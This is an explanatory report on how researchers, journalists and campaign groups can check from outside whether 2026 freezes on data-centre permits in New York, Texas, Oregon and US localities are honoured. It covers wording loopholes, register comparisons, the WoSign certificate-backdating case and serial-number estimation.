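# Checking from outside whether a freeze on compute or training licences is honoured

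## Compute licences, training licences and what it means to freeze them

A licensing freeze is a government's decision to issue no new licences of a stated kind, for a set time or until a stated condition holds. Newspapers and lawyers usually call this a moratorium or a pause. In 2026 hundreds of towns, cities and counties in the United States froze licences for data centres, the sites where companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and members of Congress introduced a bill to stop the building of AI data centres nationwide. Some people outside the government have good reason to check whether officials are honouring a freeze, but they have no access to the licensing office and no right to enter the data centres. What they can find out depends first on what the licences are and which acts would break the freeze.

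### Data centres and the permissions they need

A data centre houses computer servers, along with storage, networking equipment, power supply and cooling. The servers run day and night and give off a lot of heat, so a site can use very large amounts of electricity and water (Indiana Public Media, *Over half of Indiana counties now restrict data centers*, 2026). The biggest sites, known as hyperscale, hold thousands of servers and often cover more than a million square feet, according to Local Progress' *No Buildout for Billionaires* (2026), a campaign memo for local officials who want to slow such projects. Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026) reports that more than 3,000 data centres were operating in the United States in February 2026, with at least 1,500 others in development.

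Large AI models need such sites because they require so much arithmetic. To train a model, a developer runs vast quantities of data through it and adjusts its billions of internal numbers a little at a time. The usual measure of this work is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. An AI chip performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need 2.5 × 10^10 seconds, or nearly 800 years, to complete a training run of 10^25 operations. Ten thousand such chips could do it in about a month if they exchanged intermediate results over very fast connections, which are much easier to arrange in one building. Answering users' questions with the finished model takes additional chips.

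A developer with a plan and land still needs several permissions before any server can run. Zoning, the local rules on what kind of building may stand where, usually comes early. In Delhi Township, Michigan, developers proposed a campus of up to one gigawatt, possibly costing more than $10 billion, on 423 acres that the township had not zoned for industry. They would have needed a zoning change, and the township also had a 12-month moratorium in place. The trustees voted 6–0 against the project before the developers had applied for anything, according to WOWO's *Michigan township votes unanimously against proposed $10 billion data center*. Where zoning is no obstacle, a project may still need a special-use permit, site plan approval and a building permit. Some places require less. Charlotte, North Carolina, allows data centres by right in eight of its zoning districts, according to TechRadar's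 *US counties are desperately trying to stop data centers from taking over*, so a developer there needs no city council vote.

State agencies issue environmental permits for things like backup generator exhaust and waste water discharge. New York's statewide freeze of July 2026 applies to these permits, according to a law firm's alert on Mondaq. A data centre also needs a utility to connect it to the grid, and a regulator may have to approve the arrangement. In October 2026, for example, Indiana's utility commission approved a $737.3 million plan to supply a 390-megawatt Google project. A local authority can also refuse water and sewer service. The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) describes a municipal utility that froze both for data centres. Finally, a data centre needs chips, and the United States requires an export licence to ship the most capable AI chips to certain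 countries, including China. A data centre abroad may therefore need US approval that one in Ohio does not.

In this report, a licence is any official permission without which an activity is unlawful, whatever it is called. A compute licence is one a company needs to build, expand, power or equip a data centre. A training licence is one it would need to train an AI model above a stated size or capability. The register is the official list of licences, with the holder, date, place and terms of each. American data centres don't really have a single register, since a county planning office holds some of the entries and a state environmental agency holds others. The cut-off date determines whether an application or a licence falls under a freeze. A pre-freeze licence is one the government granted before that date, and it usually stays valid.

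Local governments routinely handle compute licences. No training licence appears to be in force anywhere, though a single overlooked statute would refute that. The nearest thing in the United States is a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Heffernan's *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, an investor's commentary hostile to the bill, notes that neither chamber had given it a hearing or a vote by early November 2026. If no training licence exists, a legislature that wanted to freeze them would have to create the requirement and withhold the licences in the same act. Checking such a freeze would also mean looking for something different, because a data centre stands in one place for years, whereas a training run is a few weeks or months of computation inside a building that may look the same before and after.

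### The freezes of 2026

In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, became one of the first American cities to ban data-centre construction for a year, and no state had enacted a freeze by March 2026, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). Maine's legislature then passed one, but the governor vetoed it because it made no exception for a project with strong local support, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*.

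Local governments moved much faster. Carolina Journal counted more than 30 in North Carolina that had adopted freezes from February on. The number had reached at least 50 by the start of October, according to WFAE's *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns* (2026). Mooresville adopted a 12-month freeze on 2 November, joining 56 other municipalities, according to a count by the television station WJZY cited in WFAE's *Mooresville approves 12-month moratorium on new data center projects* (2026). In Michigan, at least 52 communities had freezes by July, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers. The clock is ticking*. Others have followed, including Romulus, whose 180-day freeze of 9 November is reported in Michigan Public's *Data center restrictions pass in Saginaw Township and Romulus* (2026). Indiana University researchers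 list 32 Indiana counties with freezes, and a Georgia Tech tracker cited in Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) lists almost 40 local governments in Georgia.

Nobody seems to have a reliable national total of freezes. The National League of Cities, an association of city governments, listed at least 76 localities in the summer, including failed attempts, and did not claim the list was complete, according to Farmington Voice's *Dozens of U.S. Cities Enact Data Center Moratoriums and Bans*. In September, Adhikari (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker*, counted 632 jurisdictions for GatherGov, a company that extracts data from local meeting records. A month later, ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) gave the lower figure in its title, which includes outright bans. The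 state counts above total about 180 for four states alone, so the League's number must be far too low, even allowing for freezes that have lapsed. It is hard to choose between the other two. Definitions probably account for part of the gap, but Adhikari also points out that no central system exists for reporting freezes, so an outsider who wants to check one may first have to establish that it is in force.

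Most local freezes run for six to twelve months, according to the *Moratorium Nation* website. Bommarito (2026), in *Moratorium Nation*, the working paper behind the site, found local governments adopting, extending and replacing them almost weekly. Many also affect no specific project. Boise, Idaho, froze "mega data centers" on 10 November with no application pending, as Greenwood (2026) reports in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*. Jon Sanders of the John Locke Foundation, a free-market think tank, opposes the freezes. He told Carolina Journal that he doubted local ones would have much practical effect, because few places have the power lines, water and land that a data centre requires. Where no one wants to build, officials can keep a freeze without effort, so an outsider who finds it unbroken learns little about their good faith.

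The federal proposal would cover the places where companies do want to build. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The Act covers any site used to develop or operate AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that is equipped either for liquid cooling or to supply 20 kilowatts or more to a single server rack. Construction and upgrading of these sites could not "commence or proceed" until Congress had passed laws on the safety of AI products, the sharing of the economic gains and the effects of data centres on utility bills, climate and communities, and had expressly ended the moratorium.

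Strictly speaking, the Sanders bill would ban building rather than freeze licences. It makes no exception for projects under way, so even a company with every permit would have to stop. The bill is not law, and in early December The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* still described it as a proposal. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless this one passes before January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. A Republican senator, Josh Hawley, called for a moratorium of his own in November, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

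### How a freeze can fail

A freeze can fail in three ways. The most obvious is that the government issues a new licence. It may do so openly, by voting for an exception, or secretly, by leaving the licence off the register or backdating it. The government has then broken the freeze, but the company may have done nothing unlawful, since it asked for permission and got it.

During a freeze, a government can also change an existing licence instead of issuing a new one. Officials can approve an expansion, renew a licence that is about to expire, or let the holder transfer it to a company that could not have obtained one itself. If a county amends a site's licence from 50 megawatts to 300 during a freeze, the register shows no new entry, but the county has permitted five-sixths of the site's capacity during the freeze. Whether that is a breach depends on the terms. Edmond, Oklahoma, refuses rezoning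 and building-permit applications that would allow anyone to build, expand or operate a data centre, as Greenwood describes, so such an amendment would plainly break Edmond's freeze. It is less clear whether it would break a freeze on "new" data centres. The government is responsible for the breach if officials approve a change that the freeze forbids, but the company is responsible if it builds beyond its licence without seeking approval.

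The remaining possibility is that a company builds a site or trains a model without a licence and the government lets it. The company breaks the law first, but the government also breaches the freeze if officials know about the unlicensed work and leave it alone. Although no licence was issued, the company gets everything a licence would have given it. An outsider would have to show that officials knew, which a dated letter of complaint can do, and that they had time to act and did not.

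Construction during a freeze does not by itself show that the freeze has been broken. Projects with zoning, a complete application, vested rights or work already begun may generally continue, according to Carolina Journal. A developer acquires vested rights by relying on an earlier permission, typically by spending money, and The Legal 500 warns that when these rights arise varies by state. Lyon Township, Michigan, adopted its freeze in May, after it had approved Project Flex, a campus of 1.8 million square feet, so the freeze does not apply to that project. Pima County, Arizona, also exempted two projects from its 120-day pause. In Chatham County, North Carolina, a developer sued over a planned 750-megawatt site on which it claimed to have spent more than $11 million in reliance on a county zoning permit, Mondaq reports. WFAE describes the challenge as successful.

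Freezes can also end early. Hill County, Texas, rescinded its freeze after two weeks, under threat of a $100 million lawsuit. A licence issued after a freeze is rescinded, expires or is ended by a court order does not violate it, so an outsider who reports a breach raises a false alarm.

### Who checks from outside

The likely checkers are researchers, journalists, campaign groups and other states. The campaign groups already have some practice. *How Data Center Organizers Do Their Work, and Where It Goes Next* (Totoni, Gustafson and Jackson, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 participants in the opposition to data centres. Many of the people involved had never tried to influence local government before, but they file public records requests and collect evidence with phone recorders, pole cameras and drones. They learned to do this to stop projects, and could use the same tools to monitor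 a freeze once they have won it. They are not neutral, however, and a group that has fought a data centre for a year is likely to mistake ordinary deliveries for breaches.

Other states have a different interest in checking a freeze. A government that holds back its own industry on the condition that others do the same needs some way to know whether they have, and it will not want to rely on their word. The findings in the U.S. Senate bill cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused too. They also quote a 2023 open letter that asked for a pause to be "public and verifiable".

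An inspector with a right of entry is in a much stronger position than an outsider. The inspector can count the racks, read the meter and ask for the contract, and a company that refuses faces legal consequences. Under the bill, the Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. An outsider has only what is visible from public land or the air, what public-records law makes available, and what insiders choose to tell. A company's refusal to answer an outsider is not evidence that it is keeping or breaking the freeze.

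But the inspector works for the government. This matters little when a company has built without a licence and the authorities want to know about it, but a great deal when the government itself has secretly issued a licence or enlarged an old one, because the inspector then answers to the party under suspicion. The bill would give outsiders some help by requiring the Secretary to publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre's energy use, water use, and land and utility agreements, which they could compare with their own observations.

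## How the wording of a freeze decides what outsiders can check

New York was the first state to freeze compute licences statewide. On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which headlines called a data centre moratorium. It directs the state's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) to hold certain permit applications from large data centres without deciding them. A company can still lawfully build even a very large data centre in New York while the order is in force, because each clause that defines the freeze also limits what it covers. To show that a project breaks the order, an outsider needs a separate fact for each clause. Some of these facts are in public files, and others are known only to the company.

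### New York's Executive Order 62

The order covers only permits that DEC issues, and expressly leaves local governments free to grant zoning approvals, site plans and building permits. A project above the size limit may therefore be able to go ahead on local approvals alone if it needs no discretionary permit from DEC, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). To check whether the order covers a project, an outsider has to know which state permits it needs. Registers list only permits that companies have applied for or received, so the outsider has to work this out from the project itself. For example, a site with wetlands or dozens of diesel generators probably needs a permit from DEC.

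Even within DEC, the order stops only discretionary permits, which officials may refuse after weighing the case. Officials can still issue ministerial permits, which they must grant to anyone who meets the published conditions. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), another law firm's briefing, gives as examples registrations and coverage under an existing general permit for water discharges, where the builder agrees to standing rules instead of getting its own permit. A document of this kind dated August 2026 is therefore not evidence of a breach. The type of permit normally appears on the document, so anyone with a copy can easily check whether the order applies to it.

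The size limit is much harder to check. The order applies to data centres that "consume or can consume" 50 megawatts or more. The words "can consume" help an outsider, because a company cannot avoid the freeze by running a 70-megawatt site at half load. But they don't settle which figure counts. A site might have 60 megawatts of transformers, a 48-megawatt agreement with its utility and 40 megawatts of servers installed so far. It also matters whether the figure includes cooling. If cooling adds a fifth to the load, 45 megawatts of servers make a 54-megawatt site. A permit application may state one of these figures, though the company chooses which. Without it, an outsider has to estimate the site's power from images, and such estimates are too rough to settle a case close to the limit. Cuddy & Feder's *New York's First in Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium* (2026) gives the rule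 of thumb that data centres of this size typically span at least 150,000 square feet. This might help an outsider rule out small buildings, but it is least reliable for AI sites, which pack far more power into each rack.

New York's pause exempts a project only if the state's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) had found its application complete before 14 July, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Exempt projects proceed under the old rules, and other applications wait. The filing date and the state of construction don't matter, so an outsider who sees building work in June can't tell from it whether a project is exempt. The outsider needs the date of DEC's finding, which is often available because DEC announces complete applications for major projects in a weekly public bulletin. No project can join the exempt group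 after 14 July unless someone backdates a file. Governor Hochul put the number of pending applications at 30, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). Anyone who obtained the 30 names and the completeness date of each would know which of them could still lawfully receive a discretionary permit.

The order also exempts facilities "primarily used for" manufacturing, research, education or medical care. Part of this exemption is easy to check, because it names Empire AI, the state's own research computing consortium, and accredited colleges and universities. The rest depends on what the computers mostly do, which an outsider can't see and the operator can change after DEC has issued the permit. Davis Polk advises clients in early-stage development to consider whether an exclusion applies or whether they can restructure the project to fall below 50 megawatts.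 Both are lawful, so an outsider should expect more 45-megawatt projects and more research facilities, and should not treat either as evidence of a breach.

Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, note that one provision lets DEC require any applicant to state in writing whether its application relates to a data centre. That statement could be useful because a developer applying for a "logistics campus" would have to tell the truth or leave a dated false statement on file. But DEC does not have to ask, and an outsider would still need to obtain the answer.

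Finally, the freeze has no clear end date. It lasts until the Department of Public Service, which works on utility regulation, submits a final environmental impact statement on data centres together with its findings. Kosek and Lee report a 12-month deadline for the statement, but Foley & Lardner and Davis Wright Tremaine find no deadline in the order. Phillips Lytle's *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026) traces the confusion to the governor's press release, which promised a pause of up to one year. The firms that find no deadline are probably right, since Kosek and Lee later call the one-year figure a target. Nobody can say in advance when the freeze will end, but the final statement will be a public document, so outsiders can check whether the freeze is still in force on a given day.

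### The legislature's 20-megawatt bill

The legislature had already defined a freeze differently. On 4 June it passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The Act would impose a one-year freeze on state permits for new data centres with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more.

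An outsider could check the Act more easily than the order in two respects. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains that the Act exempts projects that had started construction by the date it takes effect. A dated aerial photograph can show whether building had begun, though there would still be arguments over whether clearing trees counts. The Act would also require a public hearing on each project and a notice telling residents its projected energy use. This would make the company's own power figure public before any permit is issued, and a journalist could compare it with the limit.

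But the Act also exempts modifications, renewals and reissues of existing approvals. Unless the state read "modification" narrowly, an operator could lawfully enlarge a site by having its approval amended.

By 23 November Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the bill, and she has until the end of the year to decide, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). Two days later WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026) still described the decision as ahead of her. A member of her staff called the bill complicated and described her order as the fastest way to act while talks with the legislature continued, Foley & Lardner report. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers the order. If she signs the bill, or settles on a compromise at 20 megawatts, a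 project designed to stay just under 50 megawatts could fall under the freeze.

### Renewals, and the mining freeze of 2022

More than 130 data centres already operate in New York, so how a freeze treats existing sites matters. The order stops applications for "expansion" as well as construction, but Kosek and Lee find nothing in it about renewing or reissuing permits for projects already being built. They warn that DEC may read the order more broadly than its text supports. Until DEC publishes its view, an outsider who finds a renewal cannot tell whether it breaches the freeze.

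In November 2022 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a two-year freeze on new air permits for fossil-fuel power plants that supply electricity directly to cryptocurrency mines on site. The freeze applied to "proof of work" mining, the method bitcoin uses, in which computers use a lot of electricity competing to solve an arithmetic puzzle. Miners who bought power from the grid could carry on, and so could existing plants. The state's Department of Environmental Conservation could renew those plants' permits unless the renewal would increase the amount of electricity the mining used.

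The part about new permits was simple to check because the state has few fossil-fuelled plants, each needs an air permit, and an outsider could read all the permits. The renewal test was harder to check because it depended on how a plant divided its output between the mine and the grid. A plant could burn the same gas as before but sell less power to the grid and give more to its mine, and its emissions would not change. To detect this, an outsider would have needed to know how much power the mine used on the day the freeze began and how much it used later.

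The best-known plant was Greenidge, a former coal station on Seneca Lake that had switched to gas and then to mining bitcoin. In June 2022, five months before the freeze, DEC refused to renew its air permit, saying the plant was inconsistent with the state's climate law. Greenidge contested the refusal and kept running throughout the freeze, which lapsed in November 2024. Someone who saw the plant mining at full power in 2023 and took this for a breach would have been wrong, because the freeze never required it to stop.

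### Two pauses in Texas

Texas introduced two freezes in 2026 that differed in wording and results. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres waiting to join the grid. The same day ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. A data centre that generates all its own electricity needs no such approval, so the pause did not affect it. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, told a committee of the Texas House that the pause could encourage developers to build gas plants on site.

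To apply this freeze to a particular project, an outsider would have to know whether the project will be self-sufficient in power. Many developers apparently don't know this themselves. According to ABC13's *TCEQ resumes data center permits before ordered review is completed*, the developers of 63% of the medium-sized projects could not say when ERCOT asked them.

On 21 September Abbott closed this gap by writing to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), which issues air and water permits. His letter also covered self-powered sites and set no minimum size. Its weakness was that it described the freeze in three different ways. It told TCEQ to "halt all permits sought by data centers", told it to pause the "issuance" of permits, and barred state agencies from moving forward with "regulatory approvals". National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Orders TCEQ to Pause All Permit Issuance*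 (2026) noted at the time that this left unclear whether TCEQ could keep processing applications without granting them, and what happened to permits that need no decision. Under some of the state's standard permits, a developer registers and may start building within 45 days unless TCEQ's executive director objects, so TCEQ would let those projects through by doing nothing.

Both points came up within a month. FracTracker Alliance, which monitors the oil and gas industry, searched TCEQ's public records with Public Citizen and on 19 October published a list of 35 actions the agency had taken for data centre projects since the letter. TCEQ had fast-tracked or assigned engineers to 14 applications, approved stormwater coverage for 11, certified emissions estimates for seven and issued public notices for three, according to Truthout's *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Greg Abbott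 Ordered a Pause* (2026). The same day, TCEQ wrote to the governor that it had paused every application subject to his directive. Abbott's press secretary responded to the groups by saying that no permits had been approved.

That reply is a fair answer for the 14 applications under review and the three notices, if "halt" meant only "do not grant", but not for the stormwater approvals. A developer who disturbs an acre or more of land needs one before building, so they are regulatory approvals in any ordinary sense, even though TCEQ's spokesperson called them "automated authorizations" that gave no right to operate a data centre, according to Marfa Public Radio's *TCEQ closes online permitting system, after watchdogs accuse agency* (2026). TCEQ's own conduct supports this reading. After the report came out, it suspended at least 17 approvals and closed its online filing system so that staff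 could check each application by hand. The seven emissions certifications stayed in its records as "issued", according to Texas Public Radio's *TCEQ suspends stormwater approvals, other data center-related reviews appear unchanged* (2026).

In New York, coverage under a general stormwater permit would have been lawful because Hochul's order exempts ministerial approvals. The Texas groups could call the same kind of approval a breach only because Abbott had written "regulatory approvals" without qualification.

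The Texas permit freeze was as unclear about when it would end as about what it covered. Under Abbott's letter, it was to last until ERCOT "completes its review". On Friday 13 November his office notified TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and by the following Monday TCEQ was issuing permits again. ERCOT's full findings were not due until 10 December. Public Citizen's *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026) accused TCEQ of restarting without telling the public. Because Abbott had ordered the freeze himself, his office could presumably end it at any time, so the November permits are better described as following an early end to the freeze than as breaches of it. But anyone who compared the permits with the letter that week, without knowing about the notice, would have concluded that they were breaches.

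The August pause on grid approvals still seems to be in force. National Law Review found no notice lifting it as of 28 November, and the state's utility commissioners are due to discuss ERCOT's reports on 17 December. Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passes new laws, according to KRWG's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Texas may therefore have a third freeze in 2027, with new wording.

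### Oregon's shorter text

KLCC's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026) reports that Governor Tina Kotek of Oregon directed the state's environmental regulator in October to pause all air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centres until July 2027. Because the directive covers data centres of any size and on any land, an outsider doesn't need to estimate a site's power, and a developer gains nothing by splitting a project. It also expressly includes expansions and names an end date. A campaign group, Oregon Rural Action, obtained and circulated the governor's letter, so the people most likely to check the freeze have its exact words.

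Kotek also told the regulator to stop processing applications from cities and counties that want to renew or modify wastewater permits "to accommodate data centers", in KLCC's words. This clause is harder to check because a growing city has many reasons to enlarge its treatment works. An outsider would have to show that the extra capacity was for a data centre, for instance from the city's engineering report or a contract with the company.

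The pause has met strong resistance where the industry is concentrated. The council in Umatilla, a city with four operating data centres, declared an emergency over about $6 million in expected revenue and asked Kotek to reconsider, according to TechRadar's *Oregon city declares 'state of emergency' after statewide ban*. Nothing suggests that she has.

### A 90-megawatt project in two halves

Suppose a developer wants to build 90 megawatts of data centre in upstate New York and files two applications, through two subsidiaries, for 45 megawatts each. Each application is below the order's 50-megawatt threshold. The order would count the two facilities as one data centre, and so above the threshold, only if they were "on the same site or contiguous sites".

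If the two parcels touch, the order covers the project. The outsider can prove this from the county's parcel map without showing who owns them, because the definition depends on location. Read literally, it would also merge two unrelated, neighbouring 30-megawatt data centres. Adding the halves together also makes the power estimate much easier to defend. With an error of 15% either way, a single building estimated at 45 megawatts could be anywhere from about 38 to 52, so the outsider can't show whether it exceeds the limit of 50. Two of them together come to at least 76 megawatts, even if both estimates err in the same direction.

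Now suppose the developer puts the second building two miles away and joins the two by a private fibre line. The sites are no longer contiguous. An outsider might be able to show that the same parent company owns both, that they share a substation and that the same engineers designed them. But the order doesn't mention ownership or shared equipment, so the project would be lawful avoidance, and a campaign group that called it a violation would be wrong.

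A freeze could change that by adding together all data centres under common control within a stated distance. Federal air pollution rules have long had to deal with companies that divide one factory into several, and regulators applying them consider both whether the parts are under common control and whether the properties are contiguous or adjacent. Outsiders would find common control hard to check, because developers often apply through shell companies whose owners are hard to trace. A safer rule would also count sites as one if they share a substation, a power plant or a dedicated data link. Substations and power plants are visible from the air, and grid filings may show the rest.

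A lower limit would also help by making it more expensive to split a project. A developer could keep a 90-megawatt project under a 50-megawatt limit by splitting it between two sites. Keeping it under the legislature's limit of 20 would take five sites of 18 megawatts, each with its own land, cooling and power connection.

### Wording that an outsider could check, and why governments avoid it

Drawing on these cases, an agency could word a freeze so that outsiders could check it mostly from documents and would seldom need to know what was happening inside a building. The agency would promise not to issue, renew, enlarge or transfer any air or water permit, by decision or automatically, for data centres of 20 megawatts or more. It would take the power figure from the largest capacity stated in any application or grid request, and add linked sites together. It would publish a list of exempt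 projects on the first day and allow no others. The freeze would end on the day the agency published a notice ending it. No state has adopted a freeze as tightly worded as this, partly for good reasons.

Some of the reasons for exempting permits from a freeze are legal. A governor can direct a state agency but has much less power over a town's zoning board, which probably explains why Hochul did not freeze local permits. If a statute obliges officials to grant a permit to anyone who meets its conditions, an executive order telling them to refuse exposes the state to lawsuits. Even for discretionary permits, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers it unsettled how far a governor may suspend processing on her own authority, and whether some developers have vested rights. Exempting complete applications lowers the risk of a lawsuit. A legislature has more freedom on most of these points,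 so a freeze by statute can be stricter than one by executive order.

The practical reasons are about harm to people the freeze was not aimed at. Hospitals and universities need computers too. Hochul said in May that she did not want to be "inhospitable" to a growing industry, and a limit of 50 megawatts spares smaller firms. Broad wording has already delayed other projects in Oregon. In *Gov. Kotek pauses data center projects on state land until 2027*, Porter (2026) reports that in September, before the permit freeze, Kotek paused all unapproved requests to use state-owned property for data centre projects, including easements and rights-of-way. The state's transportation department then held up 20 applications to lay fibre-optic cable, according to *Oregon Governor's New Order Pauses Fiber Broadband Projects* (D'Attaray, 2026). An exemption for fibre would solve this, and an outsider could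 still check it if it named the 20 applications instead of exempting cables "not primarily for data centres".

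## Testing the licence register for hidden or backdated entries

Officials who want to break a freeze secretly can backdate a licence, leave it off the register or enlarge an old one. An outsider who can see the register can test for all three without visiting a site. Most odd entries have innocent explanations, so a suspicious result usually justifies asking for the file and only occasionally proves a breach.

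### Comparing dated copies

The cheapest test is to download the whole register every week and compare each copy with the one before. Many online registers display only the current version, so someone who starts saving copies after hearing a rumour has no earlier version to compare them with. Ideally, the first copy should predate the cut-off. Depositing each copy with a web archive or a university library also helps, because an agency accused of altering its register may otherwise reply that whoever saved the copy altered it.

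If an entry dated 2 July is missing from the copies saved in July and August but appears in September, the agency may have backdated it, or a clerk may have been slow. To judge which is more likely, the outsider can use the saved copies to work out how long the agency usually takes to post a permit. If the usual delay is ten days, a few entries with earlier dates will appear in the fortnight after any cut-off even without backdating. An entry that appears ten weeks later needs explaining, as does one that disappears, though agencies do delete duplicates.

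Comparing two copies of the register also reveals changes to old licences, which a search for new entries would miss. The outsider matches the copies by licence number and lists every licence whose area, capacity, holder or expiry date differs. A data centre's capacity may be hidden in a technical field. For example, if an air permit covered 12 backup generators in June and covers 40 in October, the site is probably much larger, even if the permit gives no figure in megawatts. A new holder may only mean that a company has changed its name, which the company registry will show. But officials can also pass off a new licence as an adjustment to an old one, as has been suspected with disputed logging contracts in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

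Some regulators publish their changes to existing licences. China licenses video games individually, and its regulator issues updates when it alters a licence. Moomoo's *China issues 95 game licenses for April including for Tencent* mentions two older games, *Diablo: Immortal* and *Farlight 84*, whose licences were altered to add PC versions. A similar list of amendments for a compute register would spare outsiders most of the work of comparing versions of the register.

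### Dates that don't fit

An official can easily type a false date on a licence, but making every related record agree with it is harder. The application and the fee payment each have a date, and the treasury may have recorded the payment separately. In many places the agency also had to publish a notice in an official gazette. For example, if New York's environmental department says it found a major project's application complete on 10 July, the notice should appear in a July issue of its weekly bulletin. Nobody can insert the notice later without replacing copies that other people already have.

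The time between application and grant is weaker evidence. If permits normally take five months and one took nine days, an outsider has reason to look at it. But applicants and officials often lawfully hurry to finish before a cut-off, so one would expect many licences dated in the final week even if everyone were honest.

A well-documented case of backdating comes from web security. A browser checks that it has reached the real site using a certificate, a small file that a company called a certificate authority issues to the site's owner. Certificates once relied on a method called SHA-1, which became too weak to trust. From 1 January 2016, industry rules barred authorities from issuing new SHA-1 certificates, but browsers still accepted many older ones. The rule worked much like a licensing freeze with a cut-off date and an exemption for earlier licences.

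Mozilla's page *CA/WoSign Issues* describes how investigators caught WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, backdating SHA-1 certificates to before a ban on issuing them. They examined 939 of these certificates, all made from a single template. Nearly all were dated on working days, presumably because an employee had to act before the system issued one. Sixty-six were dated on a Sunday. Four of these were dated 6 September 2015, when people in China were working to make up for a holiday. The other 62 were all dated 20 December 2015, an ordinary Sunday twelve days before the ban.

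That made the 62 certificates suspicious but didn't prove that any one of them was backdated. The proof came from timestamps signed by a public log, which some certificates contain. An authority has to obtain the timestamp before it can sign the finished certificate. Three of the 62 contained timestamps from January 2016, one as late as the 18th. The investigators also found pairs of certificates for the same website. One site had a SHA-1 certificate dated 20 December and a certificate of the newer, permitted kind dated 5 January, yet the log had timestamped them 17 seconds apart.

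Three more of the 62 had timestamps from 31 December. WoSign had backdated these as well, but issued them before the ban, so they did not violate it. In its own account of 64 certificates, WoSign put nine in this group and described 47 as normal orders. An outsider who treated every certificate with the suspicious date as a breach would have raised several false alarms.

WoSign at first denied the allegations but later admitted backdating the 64 certificates, according to the PKI Consortium (2016), an industry association. Google (2016) then announced that its Chrome browser would reject certificates that WoSign issued after 21 October. The Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young was WoSign's official auditor throughout, and Mozilla criticised it for missing several problems, according to the technology news site The Register (2016).

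Some of these tests would also work for permits. An outsider can look for permits dated on a public holiday, or signed by an official who had not yet taken up the post. If a county permit dated August lists the same site's state permit as "pending", but the state permit is dated June, the state permit may have been backdated. Paper permits rarely come with evidence of their date as strong as the signed timestamp, though a dated email with the permit attached comes close.

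### Missing numbers, and estimating how many there are

Many agencies number their licences in order. If a register runs from 401 to 460 but has no 447, officials may have issued that licence and left it off, or they may never have used the number because an applicant withdrew or a clerk made a mistake. Outside checkers can compare the share of missing numbers with the share before the freeze. If 12 of 400 numbers (3%) were missing before the freeze, about two of the next 60 should be missing at the same rate. Chance would produce nine or more less than once in 10,000 tries. Nine gaps would therefore show that something had changed, but the cause could be innocent, such as one developer withdrawing nine applications together.

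Sometimes an outsider has no register at all, only a few licences that turned up in a lawsuit, a loan document or on a site fence. Their numbers still allow an estimate of how many the agency has issued. Statisticians call this the German tank problem, after the Allies' use of gearbox serial numbers to estimate German tank production in the Second World War. Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, derive the standard formula:

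N = m(1 + 1/k) − 1

Here k is the number of licences found, m is the highest number among them, counted from the last licence before the freeze, and N is the estimated total. Suppose that last licence was number 460, and an outsider finds four licences dated after it, numbered 463, 469, 474 and 480. Then k = 4, m = 480 − 460 = 20, and N = 20 × 1.25 − 1 = 24. The agency has probably used about 24 numbers since the freeze began.

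The derivation assumes that every set of k numbers from 1 to N is equally likely. For the highest to be m, the set must include m and take its other k − 1 members from the m − 1 numbers below it. The probability of this is C(m − 1, k − 1) / C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The expected highest number is therefore k(N + 1)/(k + 1). With four licences, this is four-fifths of N + 1. Setting it equal to the observed highest number, 20, gives an estimate of N = 24.

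*The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (2026) explains the estimate more intuitively. The four licences found, the highest numbered 20, leave 16 unseen numbers below 20. These fall into four gaps, counting the one below the lowest licence, so the average gap is four numbers. We can reasonably suppose that about as many lie above the highest licence found, which again gives 20 + 4 = 24.

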